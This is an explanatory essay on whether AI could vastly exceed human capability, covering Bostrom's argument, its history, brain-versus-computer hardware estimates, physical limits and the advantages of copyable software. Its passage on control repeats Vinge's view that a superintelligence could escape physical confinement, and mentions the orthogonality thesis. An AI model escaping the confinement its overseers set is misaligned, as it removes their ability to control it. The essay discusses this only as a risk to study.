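# Could artificial intelligence become vastly more capable than humans, and must it think like us?

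## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long based at Oxford, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He has written about the idea since the late 1990s, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public. Nobody has built such an intellect. The argument that somebody could starts with the physical differences between brains and computers. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy a body can spare and use slow nerve cells, while a computer can fill a warehouse and use parts that switch millions of times faster. If thinking is a form of information processing, machines may one day do far more of it than people can, and in ways that work nothing like human thought.

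Bostrom summarized the argument in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcribed on Amara). He said the potential for superintelligence "lies dormant in matter", as the power of the atom once did, but that "nobody really knows" when superintelligence might arrive.

### What the terms mean

"Intelligence" here has the narrow sense that Bostrom (2012) gives it in *The Superintelligent Will*, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent to the extent that it finds steps that lead to its goal, whether or not the goal is worth having. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational,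 but he could still be a superb planner, and would then be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom's critics complain that the 2014 book does not always use "intelligence" in this sense. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies three senses in the book: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a quantity measurable on a single scale, and the means-ends skill just described. The complaint has some merit, because a program could plan brilliantly within one field and be useless in the rest, so evidence of intelligence in one sense is not automatically evidence of it in another.

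Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, writers set the bar at very different heights:

- Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asks for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, with scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among them. It may or may not be conscious.
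- The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asks for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
- Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

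A machine could meet the first of these standards and fall well short of the others, so some disputes over whether superintelligence is near are about which standard to use. All three exclude a program like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else.

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) illustrates this with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner lives through a year while about half a minute passes for the jailers, and so has plenty of time to work out what to tell them.

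A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it does best on jobs that split into parts. The scientific community is the nearest human example, since it does things that none of its members could do alone, but it does not qualify. Bostrom pointed out in the 1998 paper that it does much worse than a single brain in many fields, and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, illustrates how collective superintelligence differs from speed superintelligence. One person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

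Quality superintelligence means a better kind of thinking. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever add up to a human insight. If not, speed alone does not explain the difference between dogs and people, and there may be a similar difference between people and something else. The distinction between the three forms may matter less in practice than it seems to, because Bostrom holds that each could eventually build the others. For example, a fast enough mind would have time to design a better one.

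### Where the idea comes from

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen, first in 1959 and then in the article that later writers cite, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell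 us how to keep it under control", a condition that Chalmers omits when he quotes the passage in 2010.

Good favored building such a machine, and the article opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which is how engineers build the leading systems today. He also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the year 2000, but none did.

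Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea the "singularity" and added other routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might large networks, people closely joined to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. Vinge concluded from the steady growth of computer hardware that it would be surprising if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. But Vinge also noted that some researchers suspected single nerve cells do far more computing than most people assumed. If they were right, the machines of 1993 were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the singularity might never happen.

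In a 1998 paper, Bostrom tried to put numbers on this gap. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, carrying perhaps 5 bits each. That comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹⁴ by working up from what the retina does. Bostrom forecast that if computers kept improving at their usual rate, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. In a postscript, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005, within the forecast range, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. He had also written in the paper that backpropagation, the training method behind today's large neural networks, "doesn't scale well".

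Chalmers then put the argument into numbered steps. There will be AI of at least human level; if so, there will be AI beyond the most intelligent human; and if so, there will be AI far beyond that. Each step has a time attached ("before long" means within centuries, "soon after" within decades) and an exemption for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. The numbered steps make it easy to see what an opponent should challenge. Chalmers thinks the most crucial assumption is in the last step, which requires that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines finds the next improvement harder to make, Good's explosion may peter out.

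Bostrom's 2014 book brought these ideas together and discussed at length what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Bostrom was cautious about dates. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), quotes it as giving human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, with real chances that it would come much earlier or much later. Brundage also noted that newspaper critics kept responding to the book by listing what AI at the time could not do. Those limits don't undermine Bostrom's case for starting safety research early, which holds even if the machines are decades away.

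### The premises and what people draw from them

Put together from Bostrom's writings, the argument runs as follows:

1. Biology fixes limits on how much information a brain can process.
2. Machines do not share those limits.
3. More processing, with suitable algorithms, yields more intelligence.
4. More intelligence yields more power.
5. None of this requires a humanlike mind.

The first two premises are matters of physics and engineering, and few people dispute them in outline. The argument depends mostly on the third, and especially on the words "with suitable algorithms". Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no abstract language. Bostrom raised this difficulty in 1998 and answered it by supposing some fairly simple difference in how the human cortex develops. Blue Gene/L had enough raw processing power, by Moravec's estimate, but did not think. So processing power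 is at most one ingredient. The third premise is that once somebody has the right algorithms, adding more processing power keeps improving the results, which can be checked against the record.

In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom supports the fourth premise by arguing that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth.

The fifth premise relies on the idea of a space of possible minds, which covers all the ways a mind could be built. In Bostrom's 2012 paper, all of humanity forms a small, tight cluster in that space. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical. The premise is only that a machine could be far outside this cluster, not that it would be. Good, for example, expected man to make the first machine vastly more capable than humans "in his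 own image", and declined to guess at the principles of later machines.

If the premises hold, forecasters have no particular reason to treat human ability as a ceiling for machines. Bostrom, following the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. Forecasters also can't rely on their usual shortcut of asking what a person would do in the machine's place. Bostrom proposes that they consider what the designers set out to build, whether the machine began as a copy of a human brain, and which intermediate steps would help with almost any goal.

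The argument also implies that such a machine could be hard to control. Vinge thought physical confinement impractical because a barrier that would hold a human prisoner might not hold something much cleverer or faster. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could in principle care about nothing except counting grains of sand. On this view, making a machine intelligent would not by itself make it care about people, and anyone who wanted it to would have to arrange that separately.

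### Four separate claims

People discussing superintelligence tend to conflate four claims that each need separate evidence: that such a machine is possible, that its advantage over humans could be large, that it could come soon, and that it would be dangerous.

Chalmers offers two arguments that AI could reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and a close enough simulation of a machine does what the machine does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it too. To conclude that AI could surpass humans, one must also assume that humans are not at the limit of achievable intelligence, and Chalmers sees little reason to think they are. Someone who believes that something non-physical drives human behaviour can still resist the arguments. Chalmers finds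 little evidence for that view but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Someone could accept all of that and still reject "large", "soon" and "dangerous" without contradicting herself. She agrees that a simulated human brain, running several times faster than the original, would beat any living person at practically everything. But she rejects "large" because she suspects that hard problems grow harder so quickly that extra thinking soon helps very little. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised that possibility in 2015, in a passage that Brundage quotes, saying that the outcome might be computers about as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. She rejects "soon" because she thinks simulating a brain is centuries away. She rejects "dangerous" because the simulation would start with the motives of the person it copied, so she expects it to be about as dangerous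 as that person. Each of these reasons can be disputed. Bostrom, for instance, warns that the copying could corrupt a person's values.

Real positions are mixed in the same way. Good accepted the first three claims and thought humanity needed the machine to survive. Bostrom, who has done more than anyone to publicise the fourth, wrote in 2008 that the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%. The orthogonality thesis does not establish danger by itself either, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

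### Who takes it seriously in December 2026

For most of this history, only philosophers, novelists and a handful of scientists discussed superintelligence. Now the companies that build AI discuss it as part of their planning. Genewein and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind and including its co-founder Shane Legg, call human-level AI "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, and devote their report to what might come afterwards. They can point to AI systems that have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They still judge present models not general enough to count as human-level, and accept that the current approach may reach its limits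 by the end of the decade. Among the doubters, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects may be profound without exceeding those of the internet or outpacing society's ability to adapt. The economist Robin Hanson has criticised the concept itself. In a 2014 comment on Bostrom's ideas, which Brundage quotes, Hanson described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it".

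## How much faster and larger than a brain can a computer be?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists five hardware advantages that machines have over brains (reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*). Computers have faster parts, send signals between them faster, have room for more of them, and can store more. The fifth advantage is a mixed group that includes reliability, lifespan and sensors.

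Computer parts are about ten million times faster than neurons, but a thinking machine would gain much less speed, because a neuron does far more in one step than a transistor does. Even with a generous allowance for this difference, a machine could still think thousands of times faster than a person. A machine could also be vastly larger than a brain, but a single tightly connected machine can't be both vastly larger and vastly faster, because signals take time to cross it.

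### The speed of the parts

By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor goes through about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz). Most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second, and only a few unusual ones reach 750. At such rates, a brain can't do much more than a hundred steps in a row in under a second. People can still recognize a face in that time because billions of neurons work in parallel. Parallel work doesn't help with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so even a pocket calculator does such calculations faster than a person.

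But a spike (the electrical pulse of a firing neuron) and a tick of a computer's clock are different kinds of event. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, while a transistor only switches on or off. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate that a digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors just to multiply two 8-bit numbers. Firing rates also understate how precisely neurons can keep time. Some neurons in the hearing system of owls detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, which is less than 1/500 of the gap between spikes at 200 Hz.

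The brain's parallelism matters even more. Carlsmith estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses every second. A single 2 GHz processor that handled one of these events per tick would need between an hour and a half and six days to get through one second of brain activity, even though its parts are ten million times faster than the brain's. Engineers have to run a great many processors side by side to keep up with a brain.

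In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for the difference between spikes and transistors. They suppose that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike. Transistors switch billions of times a second and fast neurons fire about a hundred times, so this assumption reduces the machine's speed advantage from a factor of ten million or more to about ten thousand. At that speed, a mind would live through a subjective year in about 53 minutes. Bostrom thinks it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He is less sure that a humanlike mind could keep this up, since it might go mad or fall into a rut after thousands of subjective years.

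Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a lower bound on what physics permits, not as a forecast. They imagine a machine with separate circuitry for every neuron and as many of the brain's rules as possible built into the wiring. Actual AI chips instead use the same arithmetic units for many artificial neurons in turn, and they often sit idle while numbers arrive from memory. The estimate also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took well over a thousand steps in series, but nobody knows the actual number.

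Adding processors doesn't necessarily make a machine think faster either. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of a task can run in parallel, adding processors can speed it up by at most a factor of 20, because the other 5% takes as long as before. Sotala notes that computing power has recently grown mostly through more processors rather than faster ones. Such growth might give a machine the equivalent of a larger working memory, with more trains of thought at once, without making each one faster.

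The speed of current AI systems depends heavily on the task. Genewein and colleagues report that language models can take in several books in seconds. A person needs hours for one book, so the models read thousands of times faster. They write more slowly, because they produce text in pieces that each depend on the ones before. The translation of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks averaged 25 lines a minute or more, day and night. Several copies of a model can share such work, so this average doesn't measure how fast a single copy thinks. Neither figure measures the speed of machine thought in general, and a fast thinker may still have to wait for slow events such as laboratory experiments.

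### Size and the speed of signals

The second advantage Bostrom describes is signal speed, which he uses to work out how large a mind can be while still acting as one unit. If any part must be able to send a message to any other part and get an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so no two parts can be more than 0.6 metres apart. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres.

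Light covers 1,500 kilometres in the same 5 milliseconds, and a sphere that wide has a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom's main text gives a smaller figure, 6.1 × 10¹⁷, because he assumes signals travel at 70% of light speed, roughly their speed in optical fibre. That sphere is about 1,050 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet, and has more than 10¹⁸ times the volume of the largest possible brain.

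The human brain, at about 1.5 litres, is far smaller than the 110 litres this calculation allows. But the calculation uses the fastest nerve fibres, and many others are much slower. Bostrom notes that some delays within the central nervous system reach 100 milliseconds. If signals travelled at 10 metres per second, the same 10-millisecond rule would allow a sphere only 5 centimetres across, which is smaller than a human brain.

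The planet-sized machine's 10-millisecond wait is short only for a mind that works at about the speed of a brain. A mind a million times faster would need an answer in 10 nanoseconds, which limits it to 1.5 metres across even if its signals travel at light speed. During one step of the system's own work, a signal travels less far in a computer than in a brain. A fast nerve signal covers 60 centimetres between two spikes at 200 Hz, several times the width of a brain, while light covers only 15 centimetres between two ticks of a 2 GHz clock.

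Designers can therefore use the advantage in signal speed to make a mind larger or faster, but the more they use it for one, the less they have for the other. Processors spread across a warehouse have to do much of their work without receiving signals from one another, so together they can't behave like one brain running at full clock speed. Bostrom sees a similar effect between separate minds. To a mind sped up a million times, sending a signal across the world would seem to take about as long as a jet flight does to a person now. Fast minds that needed to communicate often might therefore have to run in the same building.

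### More parts, more storage, less wear

A computer's third advantage is that it can have more parts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and evolution could not easily add many more because a larger head has trouble passing through the birth canal and blood can carry off only so much heat. Wiring is also a constraint, since according to Bostrom the fibres that connect the brain's grey matter already take up more room than the grey matter itself. Engineers can house more processors in another building, as long as they can supply the power.

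Storage is harder to compare. People can hold only four or five items in working memory at once. Computers have nothing quite equivalent, and Bostrom warns against comparing this number directly with a computer's RAM. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate of about a billion bits, based on how quickly people learn and forget. A cheap phone can store more than that. If each synapse stores one bit, the total could be as high as 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes, which is a million times the first estimate. Computers can store more than either amount, since even 125 terabytes fits on a handful of large hard drives.

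A computer may have enough storage but be unable to use it quickly. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation but lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Bostrom's last group of advantages starts with reliability. Neurons are noisy, so a brain has to spread a single piece of information over many of them. Noise also limits how thin nerve fibres can be, because below 0.1 micrometres, random events in the membrane would set off false spikes. Brains also tire within hours and decline after some decades. Computer chips fail too, but unlike a brain, a program can move to new hardware.

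Machines can also have millions of sensors, but it is less obvious whether that makes them more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from their slow communication. Because people can take in and pass on so little information, they have to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine without this limit might never need to form those abstractions, although models trained on human text seem to learn at least some of them.

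Bostrom points out that a single advantage is enough if it is large enough, so someone could dispute the storage figures, for example, without refuting his argument. But all five advantages on his list are in raw capacity, so none of them supplies the right software.

### How much computing does a brain do?

To compare a whole brain with a computer, researchers estimate how many floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what the brain does. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Carlsmith studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

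His main method, like Bostrom's 1998 calculation, counts signals at synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. A simple model needs one FLOP per signal, and 100 FLOPs per signal would also cover more complicated synapses and several theories of how they change during learning. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

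Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation required to estimate the total for the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Newer neural-network models of retinal cells give much higher totals than Moravec's, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats these totals as weak evidence, because the networks may be much larger than the job requires.

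Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These estimates are for matching the brain's performance on tasks. Copying a particular brain in detail would probably take more, and Sotala cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵.

The estimates are shaky because neuroscientists don't understand how brains process information. They have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. In another example from Carlsmith's report, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the methods failed to reveal how it processed information. Some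 evidence also supports the top of the range. One neural network that imitates a detailed model of a single neuron needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 10²¹ for a whole brain.

In 2020, about $10,000 bought a V100, a graphics processor that performs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. At that rate, $10,000 buys roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026, which is Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. A company that spent $1 billion on such chips, leaving aside the cost of buildings and networks, would have about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That equals 100,000 brains if a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 1,000 brains if it needs 10¹⁷, and a tenth of a brain if it needs 10²¹.

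So the largest computers have probably passed the brain in raw arithmetic, but that doesn't mean they can do what a brain does. Carlsmith's figures apply only if the software exists and memory can keep up. They also cover only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computing. For example, one image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

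### Energy

Brains use energy more efficiently than computers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer when Bostrom was writing, drew 17.6 million watts. Later chips narrowed the gap but did not close it. A V100 draws about 300 watts. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, matching it would take ten V100s, which would draw 3,000 watts, or 150 times what the brain uses. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ratio is 15,000.

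One reason is that a brain stores its long-term memories where it computes, while an ordinary computer spends energy moving data between memory and processor. Another may be that brains do part of their work with continuously varying (analog) signals instead of digits. An analog circuit can multiply two currents with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital multiplication takes about 3,000. Genewein and colleagues accept that analog computing could in principle be more energy-efficient, and list this as a drawback of digital minds.

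At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a 3,000-watt machine with the capacity of a brain uses 30 cents of electricity an hour. That wouldn't stop anyone from running one machine, but power would be a serious obstacle to running millions. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is enough for 50 million human brains but only about 330,000 of these V100 machines, before counting the electricity for cooling them.

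### Where physics sets the limits

Four physical laws limit any thinking machine, biological or electronic. Genewein and colleagues list them among the reasons a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. The table gives rough values and uses Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power.

| Law | What it limits | Limit | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Signal speed | 3 × 10⁸ m/s | Up to 120 m/s | About 2 × 10⁸ m/s |
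| Landauer's principle | Least energy to erase a bit, at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹² joules per spike at a synapse | 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP (V100) |
| Bremermann's limit | Operations per second in a kilogram of matter | About 10⁵⁰ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | About 10¹⁴ (V100) |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits in an object of about a kilogram and a litre | About 10⁴² | 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁵ |

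Landauer's principle, the limit most relevant to engineers, sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of memory. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one possible state. The second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder lost from the memory to reappear elsewhere, as heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. On the brain's 20 watts, at body temperature, a perfect machine could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, the machine could perform up to nearly 10²¹ operations a second, about a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

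Today's chips are even further from the limit than brains are. For each FLOP, a V100 uses about a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An efficient digital circuit erases about 500 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, so a fairer estimate is that the chip uses around two million times the minimum energy. And Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. Most physicists who have studied the matter think a computer could in theory do long calculations while erasing almost nothing, though some dispute this.

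The physical limits on operations and storage are too remote to guide any design. Bremermann's limit is how fast quantum mechanics would let an object change state if all its mass were converted into energy. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that can fit in a region of a given size and energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that used all its mass in this way could perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second and store 10³¹ bits. His storage figure is stricter than Bekenstein's because he counts only the states that matter and radiation could take up in that space. Lloyd wrote that the laptop's memory "looks like a thermonuclear explosion". Bostrom calculates that it could run a simulated brain about 4 × 10²⁹ times faster than a biological one, if the work could be divided finely enough, but neither he nor Lloyd suggests that anyone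 could build it.

The speed of light is the only one of the four limits that engineers have nearly reached. Signals in cables and optical fibre already travel at roughly 60 to 75% of light speed, so no future technology can double their speed. To build a single mind that is both larger and faster, designers would have to pack its parts more closely and find a way to remove the heat.

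## What can a program do that a brain cannot?

Anyone with a program's files and enough computers can copy it exactly, but nobody can do that with a brain. Bostrom's list of software advantages, which AI Impacts reprints, is largely based on this difference. AI companies already run thousands of copies of one model at once, but they are much worse at combining what separate copies have learned. In most experiments so far, a team of copies has done far less work than its size would suggest.

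### Editing, copying and sharing

Bostrom lists five advantages of software, starting with how easy it is to experiment on. With a simulated brain, a researcher could test the effect of adding neurons to one area of the cortex or making them fire more readily. Trying this on living brains would be far harder. Sotala describes how a digital mind could run such experiments on itself. It would make thousands or even millions of copies, alter each one differently, test them all for a long time and delete those that had not improved. Better algorithms can also speed up a program more than better hardware does. Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

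Editing could extend to motives. Sotala discusses a suggestion that the operator of an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, could save it while it was rested and keen, run it until it tired, and then restore the saved version. But a mind that can rewrite its own motives can also damage them. An upload might escape its grief over dead friends by deluding itself that they were still alive, and then might not want to be repaired.

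The second advantage is that a program can copy itself. The copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a human baby is born helpless and without any of its parents' knowledge.

Copies can also share a goal. Large groups of people cooperate badly partly because each member has their own interests. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 that when everyone benefits from a result, whether or not they helped to achieve it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Bostrom uses the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Such a group would not have this problem. Sotala adds that a member might accept its own deletion as long as other copies survived. But copying alone does not produce a common goal, because each copy of a selfish person would still put itself first. Sotala accepts that uploads might cooperate no better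 than humans do.

The fourth advantage Bostrom lists is memory sharing. He imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases regularly, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Sotala describes a similar way to share skills, in which one mind masters a skill and sends it to the others as a self-contained module. Both ideas require the minds to store knowledge in a common format. Brains don't store knowledge this way, so Bostrom thinks the first simulated brains could not easily swap memories.

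Finally, designers can add new mental equipment. People find seeing easy and geometry problems hard, although seeing takes a massive amount of computation. Bostrom attributes this to the brain having dedicated machinery for vision but having to do geometry with general-purpose thinking. A designer could give a machine equally specialized machinery for engineering or business strategy. Sotala discusses Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as directly as people perceive color. People see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light, and a codic cortex would recognize just as quickly that two very different-looking programs calculate the same sequence of numbers.

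Much of this depends on how easy minds are to modify. Copying a whole mind takes only enough hardware, but someone has to understand the mind well enough to change it before they can build a new module or transfer a single skill. Sotala warns that if general intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks, with no compact theory behind it, improving it could be slow and difficult.

### Which of these exist already?

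Genewein and colleagues made a similar list in 2026, but included only advantages that grow as computers become more powerful. These include faster reading and thinking, exact copying, a larger working memory, and the ability to move between computers and share experience. They left out common goals and new mental modules, which do not come automatically with more computing power.

A company that offers a language model to the public routinely runs many exact copies of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. It can start, pause or delete a copy at any time. It can also save a copy's working state partway through a job and start ten more copies from that point.

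Copies also share what they learn, but mainly during training. Engineers divide the training data among many copies of a model. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, called a gradient, to do better on its own portion. The system then averages these gradients and uses the result to update every copy. Each copy therefore learns from all the data after processing only a fraction of it. Students can't divide up a textbook like this, because a student who reads one chapter doesn't learn what the others read.

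Working memory is another clear advantage, since a current model can work with the text of several books at once.

Models are much weaker at learning anything lasting after training. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while customers use it. A copy that spends a week on a firm's accounts can write notes for other copies, but its weights don't change. It is like a very able person who forms no new long-term memories and relies on a notebook. The developers can later train a new version on records of the work, but this falls far short of Bostrom's hourly synchronization.

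Merging is also unreliable. Engineers can train one copy on law and another on chemistry, then average their weights, but the result may be worse at both subjects. Training a single model on both sets of data is usually safer. Genewein and colleagues note that watching another agent's decisions doesn't always teach a system how to decide. Even a good record may, for example, leave out something the other agent knew at the time.

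Editing has a similar limitation. Engineers can change any weight in a model, but they can't look up which changes would make it better at chemistry, so they mostly edit models by training them further.

### One expert or a million?

Suppose a country wants a million more engineers. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, excluding university. At the midpoint of $234,000, raising a million children would cost $234 billion. Even if they all grew up at the same time, the country would have to wait two or three decades for its engineers.

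Now suppose that a company could train one program to do an engineer's job for $10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each copy also needs a computer to run on. If *T* is the cost of training, *N* the number of copies and *c* the cost of hardware for each copy, then the cost per engineer is

*T*/*N* + *c*.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, hardware that matches a brain costs roughly $10,000 in 2026. With a million copies, each engineer costs $10,000 for its share of training and $10,000 for hardware, which together is less than a tenth of the cost of raising a person. If the country needs only a thousand engineers, each costs about $10 million, far more than a person. The program becomes cheaper than people at about 45,000 copies.

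The answer also depends on how much computing a copy needs. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, which is a hundred times higher, the hardware for each copy costs $1 million. Raising people is then cheaper, no matter how many engineers the country wants. The calculation leaves out wages, electricity and repairs.

Copies would still save time. A company that already had the hardware could start a million copies of an AI engineer almost at once. If it needed accountants the next month, it could stop the engineers and run copies of an AI accountant. When engineering methods changed, it would retrain one copy and replace the others with it, while a million human engineers would each have to learn the new methods.

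But the copies would all make the same mistakes. If the original program contained an error about how a certain kind of bridge fails, so would every copy. Human engineers make mistakes too, but they studied in different places and worked on different projects, so one is more likely to notice another's error.

### How can a group be superintelligent when no member is?

Genewein and colleagues let millions of copies count together as a single superintelligence, so no individual copy has to meet their standard.

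One way a group can do better than its members is by searching. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, and a separate program can check whether a proof is correct. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If each copy of a program independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one copy finds it is 63% with 1,000 copies and more than 99.99% with 10,000, though no copy has become more intelligent. This method works only if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It also fails if all the copies miss the proof for the same reason.

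Groups can also combine different skills, which Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) call "mosaic intelligence" in *Organizing Intelligence*. They give the example of a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. They rate a team by averaging its members' scores for each skill, then taking the harmonic mean of those averages, which penalizes a weakness in either skill. The coder alone rates 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. Together they average 5 for each skill, so their team rates 5.

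Adding more coders would not have helped, because a team of only coders still averages 9 and 1. Copies of one AI model have the same problem because they share the same strengths and weaknesses. A team of people can therefore outperform a team of copies even when the AI is better than the average person. Developers can reduce the problem by training several specialists and copying each, or by giving copies different instructions.

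### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI set a large number of AI agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous open questions in mathematics. Each agent was a copy of a model that could also act, for example by running code. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds within a finite time.

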